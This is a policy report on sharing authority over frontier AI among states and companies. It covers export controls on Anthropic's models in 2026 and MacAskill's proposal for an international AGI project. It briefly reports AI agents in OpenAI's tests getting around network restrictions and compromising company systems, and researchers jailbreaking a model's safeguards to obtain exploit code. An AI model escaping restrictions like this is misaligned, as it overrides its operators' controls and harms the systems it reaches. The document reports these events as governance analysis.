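# Joint authority over frontier AI: sharing training and deployment decisions among states and firms

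## What is shared when authority over frontier AI is shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models and decide when to train, release or stop them. Under joint authority, such a decision needs the agreement of more than one party, or more than one party can block it. The parties may be states, companies or both. As of December 2026, no joint authority over frontier AI appears to exist, though people have proposed several forms of it.

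Much of the interest in sharing authority comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Definitions vary, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) observes that most describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at human level or better, with a degree of autonomy. A state that developed AGI well ahead of the rest could gain a great deal, economically and militarily, though how much is disputed. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. But the prospect of one state gaining such a lead is enough to make other governments want a say before it happens.

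### Six decisions

In a frontier model's training run, many thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training then shapes it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The chips and data centres that do this work are called compute. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

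The first decision that could be shared is whether to start a training run. Today a company's management makes that decision, largely on financial grounds. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of hardware and electricity for a leading run at about $480 million in 2025 and projects $6.6 billion by 2028, but warns that the method behind such figures has serious limits.

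Next the company decides whether to use the new model internally. Its engineers may have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor, possibly months before any customer sees it. Outsiders find this decision the hardest to observe, and it can cause harm. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* how agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved, and an ally that could veto only releases would have had no occasion to use its veto.

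The decision to release gets most of the attention, but it comes rather late. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want companies to record the earlier ones that made it inevitable.

After a model is deployed, the company still decides who may use it and which functions they get, and it can change those decisions later, as when foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. It keeps this control because customers normally use the model over the internet, while the weights stay on servers the company controls. Giving the weights to a partner government or the public is a separate decision and far harder to reverse, because the recipient can copy the file and a later vote cannot recall the copies.

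The last decision is to stop, either by ending a training run or by taking a working system offline. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work, and each company decided when and on what terms to do so.

The same few firms therefore make all six decisions. In the United States, where most of those firms are based, governments mostly request safeguards rather than require them. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that the bills in Congress to create powers to suspend or shut down a dangerous system have not yet become law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the result as three abilities held separately, with no structure joining them: companies build systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators examine them and warn of dangers, and governments regulate within their own borders.

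### From being told to holding the key

Having a say in one of these decisions can mean very different things, the weakest of which is being informed, usually afterwards. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California already requires such reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An official who receives a report can prepare for the next incident or protest about this one, but the report gives nobody outside the company a part in deciding whether the system keeps running.

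Consultation takes place before a decision, and the decider may ignore it. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks companies to let it examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Cooperation is explicitly voluntary, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. OpenAI submitted Astra. The government's standards are secret, and neither side has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls this a "de facto" licensing system, and if he is right, officials have more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. He also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a good deal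 to allies.

Auditors will probably have a similar role. Six US companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The quoted text mentions monitoring but no power for the auditor to block anything.

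A government may have a vote and still have no power over the outcome. Suppose five governments jointly own a model and vote on whether to release it. The largest has 60 of the 100 votes, and the other four have 10 each. If a simple majority decides, the largest government decides alone. If release requires a two-thirds supermajority (a supermajority is any threshold above one half), the largest needs one partner. Any of the other four will do, so they can block a release only if all of them refuse.

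A consent right lets one party, acting alone, prevent an action by withholding agreement beforehand. The clearest working example in AI is US control over who gets the chips for a training run. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November 2026, that requires suppliers to get a US licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a very small amount of compute. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A consent right is strong because delay favours its holder. If Washington does nothing, suppliers cannot legally ship the chips.

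Delay works against the holder of a halt right, the power to stop something already running. The holder has to notice the danger, decide, and act before it is too late, so the right is of little use without good information. Two American proposals differ on whether a model would keep running while a court considers the case. California officials suggested in November 2026 that the state should be able to order a model halted on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would bind at once, while the developer went to court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state has no such power now. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge first. The department could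 do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and only where the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The model would keep running while the judge decided, which could be too long if it can do its damage in hours.

All of these rights depend on somebody obeying, which matters much less when a party holds a key or a machine. Engineers can encrypt a model's weights and split the key among several holders, so that, say, three out of five must cooperate before anyone can load the model. This threshold key suits the decision to hand over weights, because a holder who disagrees can keep his share. It protects only the encrypted copy, though, so anyone who has kept an unencrypted copy and has the chips can carry on without the other holders. A party can instead keep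 the chips on its own territory and be able to cut their power. Companies already have this kind of control over one another, since most frontier developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

### How unequal the parties are

Any coalition that might share these decisions is likely to have one member, the senior party, that holds most of the capability and could act alone. A junior party contributes something useful, perhaps money, researchers, electricity or chips, but could not reach the frontier by itself.

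The gap is easiest to see in compute. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese shares match those in a May 2025 count of known chip clusters by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The *Blueprint* counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined.

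Those counts miss most of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about twelve times the sum of the *Blueprint*'s three numbers. The dates and coverage differ, but not by enough to explain that gap. The shares are therefore more reliable than the totals, though even they depend on which clusters Epoch knew about.

A newer estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production instead. It found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is close to the earlier estimate, which is reassuring because the methods are so different. The American lead may also be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports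 the same data second-hand, says the United States took 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. For Europe, the 2025 figure of 5% is still the best available. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about the same share for 2031.

China's 10% share is uncertain, partly because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that these make up about a fifth of their supply. Chips are also smuggled into China. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

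National shares of AI compute also don't show who owns the hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. When the US government acts as the senior party, most of the hardware it speaks for belongs to companies.

Junior parties have chip manufacturing and research talent to offer. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The *Blueprint* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous, since it includes people who left for American companies years ago.

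### Too weak or too strong

What a party can get from a coalition depends partly on its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it leaves or never joins. Abecassis and colleagues describe a bleak outside option for middle-sized states, which can either rely on American or Chinese systems and risk being cut off, or limit their use of those systems and fall behind. The senior party can carry on alone, roughly as it does now.

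This sort of bargaining settles the rules, which confer only formal authority, the written right to decide. Real authority is a party's actual effect on what happens. A party can have one kind of authority without the other. The Commerce Department has clear formal authority over chips for overseas data centres, but ChinaTalk doubts that it will enforce its own rule. The government's pre-release reviews carry no formal power to block anything, but companies may still hesitate to ignore them.

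Credibility, the extent to which others believe a party will carry out a threat or keep a promise, matters for a similar reason. Allies have to believe that the senior party would hold back a model if they objected, and rivals have to believe that the coalition would act on its warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly treat a power to stop as a mere claim if nobody has ever used or tested it.

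The central difficulty is how much power to give the junior members. If they cannot stop anything, they gain little beyond what they could get by asking informally, and they have little reason to contribute chips or money. But if each of them can stop everything, one small member can block a release that the others urgently need, or demand an unrelated favour in return for its agreement. The senior party may then be unable to act in an emergency, and may never sign for that reason. Members need not have the same rights over all six decisions. They could require unanimous consent before weights leave the facility, where a mistake is permanent, and only consultation on customer access, where a mistake is easy to reverse. The hardest cases are starting a large training run and using a model to build its successor, because wrongly approving or wrongly refusing either one could have serious consequences.

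Writers on the subject take five broad positions: that the leading state should decide alone, that its allies should hold weighted votes under its leadership, that a single global project should include rivals such as China, that junior states should build and govern their own systems, or that companies should share authority with their host governments. They disagree on four questions of fact: whether junior parties gain real influence, whether sharing weakens the leader's credibility, whether it holds a coalition together, and whether anyone can enforce it against the party that has the machines.

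## The case for leaving decisions with the leading state

The simplest position is that the United States, which has most of the capability, should keep the final decision. Allies would buy American AI, supply some of the chips and minerals it depends on, and give their views when Washington asks. They would have no votes and could not stop the United States from allowing or withdrawing a model. This is close to existing practice, except that American companies still make most of the decisions and the government steps in when something alarms it.

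### Winning first

The Trump administration treats AI as a race. In the introduction to its July 2025 AI Action Plan (reprinted with comments by CNAS, 2025, a Washington think tank), it predicted that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It wants America's allies to be on the winning side, but its stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" for the United States, a phrase quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*. On 5 August Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told digital ministers from several Asian countries that "American AI is open for business", offering them deals but no share in American decisions.

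In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but explains how it could do so with fewer risks. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A state can therefore deny its allies a veto while giving one to others, though everyone with a veto in her design would be part of the American project.

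These official statements explain why the United States wants to win but say much less about why allied votes would hinder that, and this half of the case has to be pieced together.

The obvious reason to leave decisions with the leading state is that one government can act faster than a coalition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). If he is right, a two-month pause to negotiate with allies over a training run would use up a third of that lead. An emergency leaves even less time. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence warnings to the president. It cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. One government could order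 all its agencies to use the system, but a coalition would have to get the warning to several capitals and then wait for all of them to decide.

Sharing decisions also makes secrets harder to keep. A government can't vote sensibly on releasing a model unless it knows what the model can do, and those details may include ways to attack unpatched software. Each additional government that receives this information gives spies another target. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing model weights. This is a good argument against giving five governments copies of the weights, but a weaker one against giving them votes, because an ally could vote on the basis of test results without holding the weights.

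Supporters can also appeal to accountability. American voters can remove a president whose AI policy goes wrong, but no electorate can remove a council of allied governments, and its members could blame each other. This is an advantage for Americans, but not for people in Germany or South Korea, who live with the decision but cannot vote in American elections.

The last reason is that a president who doesn't need a coalition's consent can bargain by threatening to withhold chips or models, or by offering them as a reward. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described this as Trump's strategy, with the American lead used to bring countries onto American systems and get them to invest in American data centres in return. An OpenAI official told Axios that the administration was good at it. Evidence from nuclear alliances bears on the separate question of whether allied vetoes would make American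 threats less believable. Promises are more of a problem for this view, since a president who can grant access without anyone's consent can also take it away.

### What allies get instead of votes

Washington's main offer is the American AI Exports Program, which Kratsios set out at the AI Impact Summit in India in early 2026. Under the programme, the leading AI companies of partner countries would build their products into the American "stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, the programme also includes financing through the World Bank and US lending agencies, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help public services abroad use AI. A partner country gets equipment, credit and a role for its companies, but no say in what the next American model may do or who may use it.

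The purpose of the programme is not entirely clear. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, sets out two competing readings. In one, the administration has no coherent vision yet and was mostly reacting to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPPi finds that views on how to deal with international partners differ between, and even within, the Commerce Department, the State Department and Kratsios's office. An ally that wants to be consulted may therefore first have to find out which of them to talk to.

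Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and the supply chains behind AI. The EU and several European governments joined it in late June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Joining makes a country a more useful partner, but it doesn't entitle that country to the models the supply chain helps produce. The White House was restricting European access to those models in the same week.

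Access to the most sensitive models is through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to give selected organisations its Mythos models for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a bank or a power company would want it before an attacker has it. Germany and other European countries asked for access after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* reports that at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could test it. Anthropic later planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic, an American company, chooses the participants, and the American government can overrule its choices.

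Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the strategy a year before most of this was in place. The title fairly describes the Exports Program. It fits Pax Silica less well, because the allies there are suppliers and may have something to bargain with.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the release, US officials, several private organisations and the AI Security Institute of the UK, a US ally, had helped Anthropic spend thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

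Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals.

The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

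Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence, and thought this order had neither.

The Commerce Department first relaxed the restrictions two weeks later, on Friday 26 June, and only for Americans. It cleared Mythos 5 for what Anthropic called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department's letter did not mention any change for Fable, according to Fortune (2026), which also quotes a Commerce spokesman defending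 the two weeks as diligent work to protect both American leadership and security.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. No statute requires his approval for a release, but after June a company would be unwise to assume it could release a model without it.

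Anthropic made all its concessions to the US government. It promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The company hopes this will be the start of a template for global coordination. For now, a foreign government that wants Mythos has to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree.

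The episode is good evidence that a single state can act faster than a group. The government went from a private company's research report to a worldwide shutdown within three days of the model's release, and allies voting together would not have acted that quickly. If the bypass had opened up Mythos's full abilities, that speed might have mattered enormously.

It probably hadn't. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is correct, Washington was withholding from its allies something they could get from China. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A defender of the order can reasonably reply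 that nobody knew this on the Friday evening, and that a false alarm does less harm than a disaster. That reply justifies the first few days of the order much better than all 18.

The other arguments for leaving the decision with the leading state were weaker. Secrecy mattered little, since the warning came from a private company and a British agency had already helped with the testing. Voters could not judge the decision, because the government's letter left out its reasons. There was not really a single decision-maker either. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a clash between National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose side thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. The dispute over Anthropic made the clash worse. A president can settle such a quarrel more easily than a coalition can, but it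 somewhat weakens the claim that a single government acts in a unified way.

### What the allies said and could do

The allies' public reactions were mild. On 1 July Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told Axios that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. In the meantime the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but that stopgap was also exposed to decisions in Washington. Regnier also said that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, went further and asked Washington to include trusted partners in the process, so that they would apply similar standards to the technology "rather than having something that gets imposed".

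Trump did not sound worried in an interview with Axios. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he said. He then criticised Europe's lack of entrepreneurship and Britain's reluctance to use energy from the North Sea.

There is one hint that the allies had some influence. Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report, reports that the controls were lifted after discussions at the G7 summit in France. Other leaders may have complained there, and Trump may have listened. But Anthropic and Lutnick both credited the work on safeguards, and foreigners were not the first to regain access. Washington also did not become more cautious about intervening. In the same month, OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of government concerns, and the White House limited the model to a small group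 of approved American companies.

The NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July was the natural place to raise these issues, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the allies to discuss the dispute only informally. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber policy, argued before the summit that any capability AI gives NATO's adversaries is also available to NATO if its members move first, but most members could get such capabilities only with Washington's permission.

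NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) covers the subject in half a sentence, in which the leaders announced that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration includes no commitment on who would supply the models or what would happen if the supplier's government withdrew them, even though a week earlier it had been illegal for Anthropic to let a German officer use Fable.

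By the time of the summit, no ally appears to have had a binding guarantee of access to a frontier model or of consultation before a cut-off. An EU delegation in the United States was still settling the scope, frequency and level of a future technology dialogue. The Atlantic Council lists two recent bilateral agreements, one with India that concentrates on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure, and one with Japan that deals partly with critical materials for AI. Neither description includes a right to use a particular model.

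### Hedging, and the leverage reply

The main objection is that access which can disappear suddenly isn't worth much, and that allies will look for something safer. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reports that Saif Khan, who once advised the US commerce secretary on technology, already sees more calls for AI sovereignty and expects much of the world to shift, at least somewhat, towards Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese model may be six months behind Fable, but once a bank has downloaded the weights, no government can switch it off by sending a letter to the developer. If Khan is right, the leading state's freedom to act alone undermines its goal of getting the world to build on American technology.

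So far the evidence for this is thin. Khan made a forecast two weeks after the order. Press reports before the summit pointed to the partnership between Helsing, a German defence company, and Mistral, a French AI developer, but the two had agreed to work together in 2025, so the cut-off can't have caused it. Earlier in 2026 the Atlantic Council judged that the risk of foreign governments using procurement to favour local competitors over American companies was still more of a risk than a reality. The EU joined Pax Silica while its citizens were still barred from Fable, which suggests it had no alternative.

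The threat of hedging may not move Washington. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that no other country is close enough in data centres or chip production to give the administration second thoughts. That could change, but a country that decided in June 2026 to depend less on American AI would need years to build the data centres, so the calm of the first few weeks is poor evidence of what the situation will be in 2030.

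Defenders of American leadership can reply that allies have ways to deter Washington from cutting them off. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the best course still available to these countries is to build leverage, negotiate access deals, become good at using AI, and make American companies dependent on them. A country that hosts American data centres, supplies materials for American chips and buys a great deal of American AI can harm American interests in return if Washington withdraws a model. Washington also needs its allies to help enforce export controls, because it can't close the black market in chips without them. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced AI processors reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls.

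Leverage of this kind can work without a vote, so it fits the view that one state should decide. But it works only if the decision-makers consider the consequences, and Leicht doubts that they do. He says the administration wanted to shut Fable down for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest measure it could find at short notice, without seriously considering the effect on allies. He concludes that no interdependence truly constrains an administration like this one, and his essay then explores what it would take for middle-sized countries to build a frontier system.

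The allies may also have been lucky in June. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, the order took Fable away from American customers too, and their losses gave Washington a domestic reason to settle the matter. The next order may affect only foreigners. The National Law Review warns companies that they may need controls to keep foreign employees and contractors, and any automated systems acting for them, away from a restricted model. Once AI developers and their customers have built those controls, the government will be able to cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access.

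## The case for weighted votes under a leading state

Allies who fear another cut-off could ask for votes as well as access. Under the second position, the United States would still lead and decide most questions alone, but a short list of decisions would need its partners' agreement. The philosopher William MacAskill set out such a plan in unusual detail, including a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

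MacAskill adds to the usual definition of AGI that it must do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow. He wants a single project to have a monopoly on development, at least for a while. A developer without close rivals could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment and could guard the weights more easily.

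But a monopoly held by one country could end in dictatorship, so he wants several democracies to share it. Their governments would distrust one another enough to insist on checks. Although one elected leader may want to rule without limits, the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to. The allies' share of power would still be small, for two reasons given in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Influence over a few decisions brings most of the benefits of an international project, and the US government is more likely to accept a plan that lets it run everything else.

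### Nine founders

The founding members would include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The others would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill considers essential to the chip supply. He keeps the group small because small groups agree faster. Some allies would form a coalition before approaching the United States, since they would bargain better together.

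Including more governments also means that more people could leak secrets. MacAskill admits this, and points out that the Five Eyes already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. That is reassuring about five of the nine founding members, but he includes the other four because of their power over the chip supply, which isn't evidence of how well they would guard a model's weights.

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to the chip supply, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some international bodies, and might get them at a discount in return for chip factories. The project would therefore depend on Taiwan for chips without giving it founder's rights, and China might still never join.

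MacAskill concedes that his list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it only as possibly the best arrangement the United States would accept. Any other country could buy shares and join, or stay outside "in good standing" by not training frontier models without permission and not attacking members. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade. For a small country that was never going to build a frontier model, good standing is a fairly good offer, but it doesn't include a seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get one.

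### A majority for Washington

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%, just under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals would get no votes, so the American share of the votes could exceed 52%. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it already dominates the field and because the likely alternative is a project that Americans control entirely.

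A simple majority would settle most questions, and the United States would have enough votes to settle them alone. MacAskill favors this because it would speed up decisions and because the United States might otherwise refuse to join. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree. It could also block any decision the other founders wanted to make.

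Three major decisions stand out: which alignment targets to choose, whether to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights. Alignment targets are the basic values and limits that developers train into a model. MacAskill wants the members to rule out a model that is loyal to a single country or person.

He worries that an international project would be bureaucratic, and that a slow or incompetent one might fall behind a competitor or lose control of its own AI. Giving the allies a say in only a few decisions should help. But deployment decisions come up often. Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models in June 2026. Unless the project worked much more slowly than these companies, its members would have to vote every few months or agree on general rules for its managers to apply. General rules would be quicker, but the managers would then decide what the rules meant in each case.

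The list of major decisions also leaves out starting a training run, and it covers using a model internally to build its successor only if that counts as deployment. The members would agree by supermajority on a policy setting the precautions required at each level of capability, and a strict policy could cover both decisions. Without such a policy, the United States could make both decisions alone.

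MacAskill wants the project to hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. He accepts this drawback because a bigger lead would let the project slow down later, once AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. The argument works only if the project does slow down then, and a government with 52% of the votes and a huge lead might prefer to carry on. The allies would have some physical protection against this, since half the computing power would be outside the United States, all the founders would have access to kill switches, and unlocking the weights would require keys from several founders.

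### What the draft treaty leaves out

Under the treaty in MacAskill's appendix, members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, and they would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold as it learned more. The treaty also adds to the main proposal's list of major decisions: the choice of company, the transfer of intellectual property, the exclusion of would-be members, judgements about who is in good standing, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty itself.

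But the draft drops the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, so major decisions need only two thirds of the vote share. If friendly non-founding countries bought 15% of the equity, they and the United States, with its 52%, could release a model's weights over the objections of all eight other founders. They could also amend the treaty, and so change the voting rules. The omission may be a slip, since MacAskill presents the draft as a plain-English sketch, but an ally should insist on restoring the condition, especially for amendments.

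The draft also has no rules on leaving, such as how much notice a member must give, whether it would get its investment back, or what would happen to data centres on its territory. A member that left but agreed to stop frontier training might keep the benefits of good standing, though the remaining members would decide that by a two-thirds vote. The terms matter a great deal because threatening to leave is one of the few ways a country with 2% of the votes can influence decisions.

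The members would have to replace this provisional arrangement with a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill wants to avoid settling important matters permanently while nobody knows what AGI will be like.

### Getting the United States to sign

Most of the inducements concern money, people and chips. Allies would share the cost. Giving other countries a say might make their researchers, and Americans who distrust their own government, more willing to help build AGI. Members and friendly suppliers could give the project priority for chips, help manufacturers expand, and refuse to sell to countries that were not in good standing. MacAskill also thinks the United States would benefit from the checks on its own government.

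Cost-sharing would be most useful if frontier AI became too expensive for companies to fund. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Even if that figure includes building the data centres, it is far above the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading run in 2028. If the lower projection is closer, American companies can keep paying for their own runs, and the US government has less need for Dutch or Canadian contributions.

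Chip-making countries could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States or offer it to China. Allies could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme on the model of Airbus, the European consortium that broke Boeing's dominance in jet airliners. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He acknowledges that these threats are far outside what governments would consider today, but expects that to change if they come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever gets it first could leave everyone else powerless.

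The June cut-off was a small test of this, and the allies' public reaction was mild. But that dispute was over one product, and few of those involved can have thought their country's survival was at stake. MacAskill also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. He is probably right, but asking for less also means the allies will have less if the United States agrees.

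MacAskill considers two views of AI that American leaders may come to hold. They may expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a year brings decades' worth of progress. They would then accept large sacrifices, and the allies might take drastic steps. Or they may see AI as a very important technology comparable to electricity, in which case sharing the expense is the better argument for an agreement. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to take the second view, but that an agreement is more likely if they take the first.

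MacAskill's support for the plan is tentative and has weakened since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Both changes make well-regulated private companies look better. Relying on private companies would also keep several developers in the field, while an international project would put the most powerful technology in one organisation. Forethought published the plan as work in progress, from a line of research that he doesn't intend to continue.

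### Why America shared its satellites

Intelsat is evidence that the United States will sometimes share a technology it could have built alone. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its origins in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it had to sell. It ordered its first satellite before any foreign partner had signed.

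Kennedy made the commitment voluntarily and without consulting the allies, and his officials had no serious plan for how an international system would work. Some European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised their technology was too far behind and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

The United States had its own reasons to share. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and Kennedy wanted a quick success in a part of the space race where America was ahead. His government also wanted to bring American culture and influence to developing countries before communism spread there. Imposing a network on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and the network needed their cooperation because each country had to build a ground station or let someone else build one. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, testified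 in 1997 that sharing also spread the risk of creating the system.

The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T. Most of AT&T's traffic was between America and Europe. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These suited poor countries better, and the American military liked their simpler ground stations.

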